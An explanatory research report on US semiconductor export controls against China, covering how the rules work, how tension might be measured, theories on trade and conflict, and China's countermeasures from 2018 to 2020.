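# Do US chip export controls on China raise tensions, and does China's view of the chips' importance matter?

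## What are the US chip controls, and how can rising tension be measured?

US semiconductor export controls bar companies from selling certain computer chips, and the machines that make them, to China without a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The current campaign began in 2018 with restrictions on individual Chinese firms, and in October 2022 the Biden administration extended it to the whole country. Relations between Washington and Beijing have been poor for most of that time. Analysts dispute whether the controls made relations worse, and whether China's reaction depends on how much its leaders think the chips matter to national security.

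### The chips and who makes them

An advanced AI chip is a processor fast enough to fall under the controls. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first built to draw images for video games. Drawing an image requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and so does training or running an AI model, which consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, an American company, doubled every 1.43 years. Nvidia held about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to an estimate in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies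 (CSIS) in Washington.

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Making chips requires software to design them and machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, etch them and inspect the result. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, the printing step. American firms dominate many of the other types of machine, and three companies with most of their staff in the United States lead in design software. A chokepoint is a technology that a country needs and that only a few foreign suppliers can provide, and China faced several at once.

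In 2022 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.) Closing such a gap takes more than money. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* cites an estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion, and notes that Taiwan and South Korea never built one. They bought foreign machines and relied on foreign engineers stationed in their factories.

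China's dependence has since fallen, at least for finished chips. The market researcher TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But that market is restricted, so supplying half of it takes fewer chips than it might seem. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the production capacity of Chinese producers such as Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, and they expect that percentage to shrink.

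### How the controls work in law

The chip controls are based on a licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and a company has to apply for permission to ship a listed item to a restricted destination. For most items in the October 2022 rule, BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. CSIS says this licence requirement is in effect a ban.

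BIS picks out chips by performance and not by brand. Its 2022 test had two parts, and a chip came under control only if it met both. It had to perform at least 300 trillion operations a second, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was there because training a large model takes many chips working together. A fast chip with slow connections, of the kind found in a games console, stayed legal. BIS later restated the first condition as "total processing performance", which Del Sozzo and colleagues write as

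TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation).

Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the number in the later rules.

The Entity List restricts buyers instead of goods. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations it names, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses one. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule. The procedure therefore makes it easier to tighten the list than to loosen it, whatever the state of relations.

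Neither tool would achieve much if a Chinese firm could have its chips made in Taiwan, so the foreign direct product rule extends US law to some items made abroad. It covers an item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. CSIS judges that every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American technology, so BIS can in effect decide what TSMC may make for a Chinese customer. BIS had already applied this rule to the telecoms company Huawei in 2020.

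### What changed in October 2022

The October 2022 rule used all of these tools. It restricted advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and any controlled item bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It also restricted equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule covered the parts China would need to build such equipment, too. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS extended the controls to more foreign-made goods. Americans also needed a licence to help the advanced factories. CSIS reported at the time that this left at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms choosing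 between their jobs and their US citizenship or residence.

The US government said it imposed the controls because China uses advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies.

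The chip ban covered every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there. Earlier controls had aimed at military users and particular firms. In 2015, for example, the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, but the university obtained them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. CSIS argues that cases like this, along with China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces the use of commercial technology, persuaded the Biden administration that it could not keep chips from China's military while selling them to everyone else in the country.

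The other departure concerned the size of the lead. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead. Under that approach, what China could buy improved as the best technology improved. Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", and the rule set fixed thresholds. If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years (about seventeen months), the speed of a chip held at a fixed threshold halves relative to the best chips over the same period, even without further US action.

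Nvidia was able to keep selling to China under the 2022 thresholds by making two versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, with connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023, BIS closed that route by dropping connection speed from the test. *All In*, a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes the new rule. BIS would restrict any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or one above 1,600 whose performance density (the same figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from combining many small chips to match one banned chip. Nvidia's A100, which the 2022 rule already restricted, has a density of 6.04 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance is about 4,990.

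The same package added two leading Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List and extended the chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies operating elsewhere. It also restricted older lithography machines, which can print finer patterns than they were built for if they expose the silicon several times and line up each exposure precisely. BIS therefore controlled machines that could align exposures to within 2.4 nanometres, whereas the Dutch government had controlled only those accurate to within 1.5. BIS also claimed authority over certain foreign machines with no American content, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls.

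Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 3.54 times the processing performance of the best chip exportable under the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the stricter thresholds in force in early 2025 (Del Sozzo et al.).

The main later changes are these; the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers those up to August 2025.

- December 2024: BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and placed countrywide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.
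- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration later rescinded it.
- Spring 2025: BIS required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, and for chip design software.
- July and August 2025: BIS dropped the software requirement and approved sales of the H20.
- September 2025: BIS extended controls to firms at least half owned by listed organisations (the Affiliates Rule), then suspended the extension in November.
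- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records.
- November 2026: BIS required licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, a change that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes.

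### Four signs of tension

Tension means hostility between governments, which nobody can observe directly. Any claim that the controls raised tension must therefore rely on visible signs. The four usable signs are official statements, countermeasures, interrupted talks and the risk of military conflict.

Official statements are plentiful and precisely dated, and they show what a government chooses to object to in public, but they are poor evidence of how strongly it objects. In October 2022 China's foreign ministry complained that the US was overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. A year later, when BIS published its package of more than 400 pages, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used almost the same words, as BusinessToday's *China Accuses US of Abusing Export Control on Semiconductors* (2023) reported. MOFCOM used them again in September and October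 2025, in two statements titled *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, which responded only to new additions to the Entity List. It would therefore be hard to tell a landmark rule from a routine one by scoring these statements for anger. Departures from the formula, such as a specific threat or an unusually senior speaker, are more informative.

A countermeasure is a step China takes in answer to a US control, such as restricting its own exports or penalising an American firm. Countermeasures usually hurt China too, through lost sales or frightened investors, so they are better evidence of tension than words. Rhodium Group notes that in the year after October 2022, China banned some products of the American memory maker Micron and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which chip and battery makers need. Escalation means that each side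 answers the other with a stronger step or carries the dispute into a new area. China's motives are harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service suggests that when Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20 chip in 2025, they may have been bargaining for access to better chips, which a government can do without being any more hostile than before. A rising count of countermeasures may also mean only that China has acquired more legal means of imposing them.

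When a government cancels or suspends talks, it shows that it will give up a channel it has some use for. But talks can improve while other parts of the relationship get worse. The year China restricted mineral exports, US cabinet officials also stepped up their outreach to Beijing, so relations would have appeared to worsen if measured by countermeasures and to recover if measured by meetings. Talks can also resume because the two governments have more disputes to discuss.

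Military risk is most people's ultimate concern, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. The two countries have not gone to war, so measurement relies on proxies such as dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft, exercises near Taiwan, and whether commanders answer each other's calls. These can show that an accident has become more likely, but they seldom show why, and chips are rarely the most direct explanation for what a fighter pilot does over the South China Sea.

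### Why timing does not settle the cause

If China announces a countermeasure three weeks after a new US control, the control may well have caused it, but this is hard to establish because the two governments rarely do one thing at a time. In August 2022, two months before the chip rule, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China cancelled several military dialogues in response. Attributing the difference in contacts between that summer and the following winter to the chip rule alone would ignore the effects of her visit. Sanctions on Russia also overlapped with the chip controls. In the September 2022 speech that announced the end of the sliding scale, Sullivan praised the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces. A Chinese official alarmed by the October rule might have been reacting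 to the chip restrictions or to the prospect of China being treated like Russia.

By 2025 the causes of tension had become even harder to separate, because the two governments were negotiating over them together. BIS reportedly held back new export controls during tariff talks, and it lifted the licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. When chips, tariffs and magnets are part of the same negotiation, the chip controls may have no clearly separable effect on tension.

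Bad relations can also cause controls. Governments restrict trade with countries they already distrust, so the two would go together even if controls did no damage. Reactions can also come before the controls do. CSIS observed in 2022 that China had been buying chipmaking equipment far beyond ordinary demand because it expected broader restrictions. A before-and-after comparison centred on 7 October would count that stockpiling as part of the earlier period, even though it was a reaction to expected controls. A fixed threshold is hard to study this way because it tightens every month and has no single date to centre the comparison on.

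The content of a Chinese response is better evidence of a link to a US chip control than its timing alone. The link is stronger if MOFCOM names a particular US rule when it announces a countermeasure, or targets the same industry. It is stronger still if China withdraws the countermeasure when the United States withdraws the rule but keeps its tariffs. Such clear cases are scarce, and even a named grievance can be a pretext, so the argument also requires an explanation of why a chip control would make a government more hostile.

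## Why might chip controls raise or lower tensions?

Scholars have described several ways that restricting trade could make two governments more hostile, and a few ways it could calm them. Most of this work is about trade or sanctions in general, so each argument applies to chips only if chips meet the conditions it depends on.

### Defensive steps that look like attacks

A security dilemma begins when one country acts to protect itself and its rival cannot tell whether the action is defensive or offensive. The rival prepares for the worst, and the first country takes those preparations as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less secure, although neither wanted a conflict. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) describes the chip dispute in similar terms. The US restricts chips to keep its technological edge and limit China's military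 power. China sees the restrictions as an attempt to contain its growth and responds by trying to make more of its own technology.

Chip controls are easy to misread because civilians now use better chips than armies do. According to Bradford and colleagues, the latest iPhone might use 3-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still has systems that use 90-nanometre chips from twenty years ago. A countrywide ban on the best chips therefore does more immediate damage to Chinese companies than to the weapons China already has, so Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that its purpose is military. American officials can reasonably reply that they are worried about how China's armed forces will use AI in future.

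The security dilemma is a less convincing explanation of tensions where the two governments' aims actually conflict. A Chinese official who took Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead to mean holding China back would have understood it correctly. To reassure that official, Washington would have had to change the policy, because explaining its intentions more clearly would not have helped.

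### Fear of losing future trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that leaders are restrained less by how much they trade now than by how much they expect to trade later. He applied this argument to China in *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022), published about six weeks before the October 2022 rule. Trade makes a country richer, and wealth eventually buys military strength, but trade also makes the country dependent on foreigners who could cut it off. Leaders accept that risk while they expect trade to continue. If they start to expect restrictions, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may use force before it sets in.

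Copeland's main example is Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo. Copeland sees a parallel in China's reliance on chips from Taiwan, and advised the US government to assure China that it would keep receiving those chips, even if it could not buy the most advanced machines for making them.

If this is right, a chip control raises tensions mainly through what it implies about later controls. The October 2022 rule stopped sales that were small compared with China's total imports, but its thresholds were fixed, so Chinese buyers could expect to fall further behind every year. Approving a particular chip later would do little to restore confidence if Beijing expected Washington to change policy again.

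The argument also requires that a country can get what it needs by force and has no better way to get it. According to a 2026 discussion of Copeland's theory in the online magazine War on the Rocks, a country's decision to start a war depends on its alternatives. Japan could seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, but China cannot count on capturing a working chip factory because, as Copeland acknowledges, an attack might destroy it. China can also spend years learning to build its own factories, whereas Japan could not create oil deposits at home. Both differences make chips a weaker motive for war than oil was.

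Copeland's historical evidence comes from his 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, which covers 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991. He counts 86.7 percent of the cases as supporting the theory. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham disputes that figure in a review in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Copeland studied crises, wars and the years leading up to them, but left out great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so his sample cannot show how often leaders expected trade to collapse and did not resort to violence. The percentage also depends on how he divided history into cases, since he treats the Cold War as eleven cases and the Napoleonic Wars as one.

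Fordham accepts that expectations about trade matter, but doubts Copeland's claim that domestic politics "hardly ever" matters. By 1941, a series of assassinations had helped bring to power Japanese leaders who were willing to fight a war that many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have responded differently to the same embargo, so 1941 is an uncertain guide to how Beijing would respond to losing access to chips.

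### Making war cheaper

An older argument for trade is that it gives countries that buy a lot from each other a reason to settle their disputes, since both would lose those purchases in a war. A US export ban slightly weakens that reason on both sides, because a war cannot end sales that are already banned.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, estimate how much this matters for the United States and China. In their model a dispute has already arisen, and each government knows its own cost of going to war but not the other's. The government that admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both have an incentive to understate. If they understate too much, talks fail and war follows, even though both would have preferred peace. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, write the probability of a peaceful settlement as

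s = min(1, (C₁ + C₂)² / η²)

where C₁ and C₂ are the consumption each country would lose in a war, and η ("eta") measures how uncertain the governments are about each other's private costs. Because the formula squares the combined cost, small changes have roughly double the effect. If s starts at exactly 1, a fall of 1.5 percent in the combined cost reduces it to about 0.97.

Mayer and colleagues get a similar result when they simulate a tariff that raises the cost of importing Chinese goods by 25 percent. Chinese exports to the United States fall by about two thirds, and the probability of a peaceful settlement falls by about 3 percentage points. The result depends on their assumption that this probability was 100 percent in 2018, which they chose because nobody can observe the true figure. If it was already 70 percent or lower, modest decoupling would leave the United States better off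 on security grounds, because the smaller loss if war came would outweigh the added risk of war.

Chip controls affect far less trade than this tariff would, so their effect through the cost of war is probably well below 3 points. Lost trade is also only a small part of that cost. Mayer and colleagues estimate that a war with China would have cost the United States 14.4 percent of consumption in 2014, when the loss peaked, and that trade ties accounted for about 1.3 points of this. Most of the rest was damage to the economy from the fighting. The main reason to suspect a larger effect is that a model of whole industries may understate the importance of a product the buyer cannot replace.

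Under the model, the controls might also reduce Washington's influence, because the more dependent country has to concede more to keep the peace. By the same calculations, China was making concessions worth 0.2 percent of American consumption in the mid-1990s and almost none by 2015. If chip controls push China to depend less on American suppliers, they would continue that trend. Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Mayer and colleagues estimate that this decoupling reduced Ukraine's wartime losses by nearly two points of consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five points.

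### What the data on trade and conflict show

Countries that get on well tend to trade more, so a simple correlation between trade and peace is weak evidence that trade causes peace. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using the spread of air freight, with data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries with a long sea route and a short air route, such as Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea and less than 3,000 by air. Politics did not determine which pairs these were, so the extra trade works somewhat like an experiment.

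CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the researchers whose study it describes, reports that doubling trade between two countries reduced the probability of a militarised conflict by roughly 30 percent. The researchers found the same result in a second test, which used the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace that shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. They also found that trade made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals, an outcome closer to tension than armed conflict is.

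Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds a smaller effect. In data from 1976 to 2014, a doubling of trade between two countries is associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the probability of a dispute, roughly a ninth of the average rate of 0.44 percent (1,178 disputes in 267,344 observations). The analysis compares each pair of countries with itself over time. The link is weak or almost absent when one country is authoritarian. Ito argues that this is because a government without elections can ignore the firms and consumers who would suffer from losing trade.

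The two studies differ most on China. CSIS lists China first among the countries whose risk of conflict fell most because of trade, but that ranking may reflect how much China's trade grew rather than how strongly its government responds to trade. Ito's method is weaker at separating cause from effect because it uses earlier years' trade to predict later disputes. But Ito examines authoritarian governments directly, and an average across all countries may not describe Beijing.

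Earlier work is also unsettled. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that trade with a particular country makes war with it less likely, while trade with everyone else makes it more likely, because the country then depends less on any one partner. They calculated that thirty years of globalisation had, on balance, raised the probability of conflict by around 20 percent for countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other and hardly changed it for distant pairs, which would include the United States and China. Ito reproduced the main result in same-year data but not with the original four-year time lag. Ito also found coding errors in one of their tests of causation, which no longer worked once the errors were corrected.

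None of these estimates applies directly to chips. They measure total trade, and a chip ban removes only a small part of it, though that part is unusually hard to replace. Their data also end before the controls began. Even CSIS, which uses the 30 percent figure to argue against broad decoupling, says there is "defensible logic" in narrow measures to reduce dependence. The figure would become relevant if chip controls led to a much wider break in trade.

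Researchers also disagree about whether war ends trade. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that states often have good reasons to keep trading with an enemy, and more reasons when their economies are closely connected. If so, trade would do little to deter war between the United States and China, and losing some of it would make little difference to the risk.

### Economic weapons and pressure to retaliate

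Even a ban that hardly changes the cost of war can provoke a response. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for the use of economic networks against a rival. International payments, data and components often pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it or shut others out. The United States has this power over chips through its authority over design software and chipmaking machines. When it uses that power, other governments see that their dependence is dangerous, so they look for ways around the hub and for other hubs that they can close themselves. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) notes that China responded with curbs on critical minerals, and argues that the American controls have often unintentionally helped Chinese self-reliance.

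A chokepoint is useful only while the target cannot get around it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the chip controls with CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's growing list of restricted goods weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. According to the article, China is better at evasion than the Soviet Union was. If so, the controls could create a lasting grievance in Beijing but only a temporary gap in chips.

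Domestic politics can add to tensions. A government that has told its citizens it will stand up to foreign powers looks weak if it accepts a public ban without responding. Its response then creates the same problem for politicians on the other side. Some companies may also want the dispute to continue. Fordham points out that groups that gain from less trade may encourage hostile policies. Chinese chip designers gain because they no longer have to compete with Nvidia's best products.

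But leaders also have domestic reasons to hold back. Copeland argues that Xi Jinping, China's president, needs economic growth to keep one-party rule legitimate, and retaliation puts growth at risk. Bradford and colleagues expect commercial and political pressure within each country to restrain both governments, and they use this to explain why the dispute has alternated between escalation and calm. Beijing's official statements are formulaic, so it is hard to tell from them how far public opinion pushes it to retaliate.

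Retaliation adds to trade losses over several months, according to *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026), which measures monthly hostility between pairs of countries using a large database of news events. The paper estimates that worsening relations since 2015 have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. Most of the hostility measured was routine and diplomatic, and this kind had no detectable effect on trade. The paper does not estimate the effect of chip controls separately.

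### Do sanctions lead to military disputes?

Research on sanctions looks closer to the chip case than research on total trade, since it concerns deliberate restrictions. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that the use of military force becomes significantly more likely after a country imposes sanctions, especially if that country is a democracy. They argue that elected leaders who have made a public threat would lose political support if they backed down. But voters and companies also press these leaders to choose sanctions that cost little at home, and such sanctions do not convince the target that the leaders are serious.

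Chip controls may raise the risk of conflict between China and countries that did not impose them. *Sanctioning violence*, which uses data on pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, finds that a state under sanctions is also more likely to face military action from countries that took no part in them. The paper suggests this is because sanctions make violence against the target seem more acceptable.

These findings are a poor basis for predicting the effect of chip controls, for two reasons. First, governments impose sanctions in disputes that are already serious, and some of those disputes would have turned violent anyway. Second, a typical sanction comes with a demand, so the target can end it by complying, and the sender may turn to force if the target refuses. The October 2022 rule aimed to keep technology from China, and it came with no demand that Beijing could meet to end it or that Washington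 might later try to enforce.

Sanctions may even replace force. Aizenman and colleagues report that over the past decade governments have increasingly used economic coercion instead of military confrontation. In their trade-weighted data, economic coercion's share of hostility nearly doubled. This is compatible with Lektzian and Sprecher's result, because sanctions can be a sign of danger in a particular dispute even as governments in general come to prefer them to force.

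### How controls might lower tension

Chip controls might reduce the risk of war by delaying a shift in the balance of power. When a rising country is about to overtake the leading one, the leader may be tempted to fight while it can still win, and the challenger may demand more than the leader will give. A week after the October 2022 rule, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), raised the possibility that the controls reduce this risk in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*. Clare's argument depends on such transitions being particularly dangerous and on the controls delaying this one.

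Even if both conditions hold, delay only postpones the dangerous period, unless the two governments use the time to improve relations or China never catches up. Delay could also bring the danger sooner. A country that expects to keep rising has good reason to wait, but Copeland's argument implies that it has less reason to if it expects others to hold it down. The two theories therefore disagree about the effect of successful controls, and which one applies depends on whether Chinese leaders think they can catch up despite the controls.

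Controls could also preserve peace by limiting China's military capability. If its armed forces have worse AI, its leaders may be less confident of winning a war and less willing to start one. For this to work, the controls have to keep chips from military users, who need far fewer than an entire AI industry does. This may be difficult, since one Chinese military university kept getting Intel processors through shell companies. Even if the controls made war less likely, they might not improve relations, because China could respond with more countermeasures and angrier statements.

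Finally, controls can give Washington something to trade, as in the 2025 deal over chip design software and rare earth magnets. However, Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that a country that expects frequent conflict with another is more willing to use economic coercion against it, but a target with the same expectation concedes less, because each concession could weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China clearly expect more disputes. A government that has justified a control on national security grounds will also find it awkward to trade it away.

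A threat may therefore be more useful than a ban already in force. Mayer and colleagues calculate that the sanctions in place against Russia in 2024 could have deterred its 2022 invasion of Ukraine if other countries had credibly threatened them in 2021. Such a threat raises the cost of war without disrupting peacetime trade. The countrywide chip ban has roughly the opposite effect because China loses the chips whether or not it uses force.

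### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clare wrote that decoupling in critical industries plausibly makes conflict somewhat more likely, but called the evidence on trade and peace "surprisingly mixed" and did not reach a conclusion about the overall effect. Clare also asked whether hostility over chips would make it harder to cooperate on problems such as pandemics and climate change.

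A commenter called aogara replied that the controls "definitely" made war more likely, because their purpose was to prepare for one. Aogara expected them to slow Chinese AI by a few years but leave the United States unable to use chips later as leverage for safety standards. Aogara thought China cared little about existential risk from AI, and so welcomed the delay but regretted the loss of influence. Which mattered more, in aogara's view, depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive. Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence that Beijing cared less than Washington did, and pointed to a Beijing research institute's 2019 principles, which called for avoiding a "malicious AI race". Aogara conceded that the answer was unclear, but still preferred that OpenAI and DeepMind, which had invested in safety, develop powerful AI first.

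Wei Dai challenged aogara's evidence that China was already replacing American chips, which was a language model trained on Huawei processors. TSMC had made those processors in Taiwan and could no longer do so under the new rule. This matters because the United States loses leverage only as fast as China finds replacements. Geoffrey Miller was more worried about how Beijing would read the rule, and expected China to invest even more in AI after seeing how much Washington valued the technology. Thomas Kwa listed mixed effects, including fewer competing developers, a better chance that an American one would build the most advanced AI, and possibly more conflict, but did not claim to know the net result.

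Two years later, a commenter on Larks (2024), *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, made the stronger claim that export controls are enough by themselves to start an arms race. The post shared news that a congressional commission had proposed a huge government programme to build AI at least as smart as humans. The commenter argued that the controls are a declaration of hostility and force the two economies apart, so each side has less to lose from racing and more to gain. Another commenter was unsure, and associated an arms race with rapidly building up weapons. A third took the more moderate view that work on the controls had probably made racing worse.

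The stronger claim goes too far. An arms race requires both sides to build quickly, and chip controls give China a reason to do so but take away some of the means. Another comment in the same discussion also counts against the claim. Its author saw very little evidence that China was racing to build human-level AI, two years after the countrywide controls took effect. If that was accurate, the controls had not started a race by late 2024, although they may have made a later one more likely.

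## How did China respond to the controls from 2018 to 2024?

China responded to every major round of US chip controls between 2018 and 2024, but for most of that time its responses did little damage. It answered the October 2022 rule, the most sweeping, with criticism and a legal complaint, and imposed its first economic penalties months later. In December 2024, it announced a ban on mineral exports to the United States within a day of new US controls.

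The table sets out the main steps. The gap is the time between the American announcement and the Chinese one.

| US step | China's official words | Countermeasure | Gap | Cost to the US or its firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2018: ban on American sales to ZTE | Will take "necessary measures" to protect its companies | Antitrust objections to Qualcomm's purchase of NXP | 4 days | $2 billion fee for Qualcomm when the deal lapsed |
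| May 2019: Huawei put on the Entity List | Foreign firms must not cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons | Plan for an "unreliable entity list" | About 2 weeks | None known |
| August 2020: tighter limits on foreign-made chips for Huawei | The list does not specifically target US companies | Rules for the list, but no names on it | About 1 month | None known |
| 7 October 2022: countrywide chip controls | "Technological bullying" | WTO complaint | 66 days | None known |
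| Same rule | As above | Partial ban on Micron, May 2023 | About 7 months | Some of Micron's $3.3 billion in yearly sales to China |
| Same rule | As above | Export licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 269 days | Direct shipments of both metals dried up |
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | Washington is abusing export controls | Export licences for graphite | 3 days | Difficulty getting licences |
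| 2 December 2024: 140 more organisations listed, more equipment controlled | Washington is "overstretching the concept of national security" | Ban on exporting four materials to the US | 1 day | Small at first, as most shipments had already stopped |

### ZTE

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally supplying Iran and North Korea, and promised to discipline the employees responsible. Instead, it paid them bonuses and lied about it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). BIS responded on 15 April 2018 by barring American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, so production stopped.

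MOFCOM said twice that week that it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *'Extremely Unfair.' China's ZTE Is Furious Over a Ban* (2018). On 19 April, a MOFCOM spokesman raised antitrust concerns about the pending $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP by Qualcomm, an American chip designer that supplied ZTE. Regulators in eight other countries had approved the purchase. Trade experts on both sides of the Pacific took the spokesman's remarks as a direct response to the ban, according to Chandler's *The U.S.- China Face-off* (2018). Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss trade until Washington had dealt with ZTE, according to Lightwave's *Trump tweets support of lifting ZTE ban* (2018).

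Xi then appealed to Trump personally. On 13 May, four weeks after the ban, Trump tweeted that the two of them were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". Bloomberg reported the next day that Chinese regulators had restarted their review of the Qualcomm deal, although Fortune (2018) cautioned that the two events might be unconnected. In July the Commerce Department lifted the ban. In return, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the department.

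China's review of Qualcomm's purchase of NXP is fairly good evidence of retaliation, since it concerned the same industry as the ZTE ban and reportedly resumed once Trump relented. But Chinese regulators had not approved the purchase when its deadline passed on 25 July, after the ban had ended, so Qualcomm gave up and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation. McDermott's *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP* describes this as apparently the first time China had failed to approve a global deal that other regulators accepted, possibly for reasons unrelated to competition. By then, any political reasons probably had more to do with the tariff dispute than with ZTE.

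### Huawei

In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, and Google and Qualcomm soon began cutting off supplies. On 31 May, MOFCOM announced that China would create its own list. Caixin Global's *China to Create Blacklist of Unreliable Foreign Firms, Individuals* (2019) called this an apparent response. According to the news site Rappler, the ministry's spokesman, Gao Feng, said the list would include foreign firms that "stop supplies to Chinese enterprises for non-commercial purposes". American law required Huawei's suppliers to stop selling to the company, and China was threatening to punish them if they did.

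China then held back. Two weeks later, amid worries about market confidence, Gao assured foreign companies that they had nothing to fear if they obeyed Chinese law and honoured their contracts, according to Caixin Global's *China Will Deliver Its Own Entity List Soon, Ministry Says* (2019). In May 2020 the state-owned newspaper Global Times suggested that Apple, Qualcomm and Cisco could go on the list, but JD Supra's *Targeted Activities Triggering UEL Designation* records that no listing followed.

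MOFCOM issued the rules for its Unreliable Entity List on 19 September 2020, nearly sixteen months after announcing the list, but still named no companies. WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020) describes the rules as a possible basis for much broader retaliation. That week the United States had cut off more of Huawei's chip supply, and the day before it had said it would remove the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok from American app stores. A commentator quoted by Global Times (2020) linked the rules to these actions, so chips were only one of the grievances.

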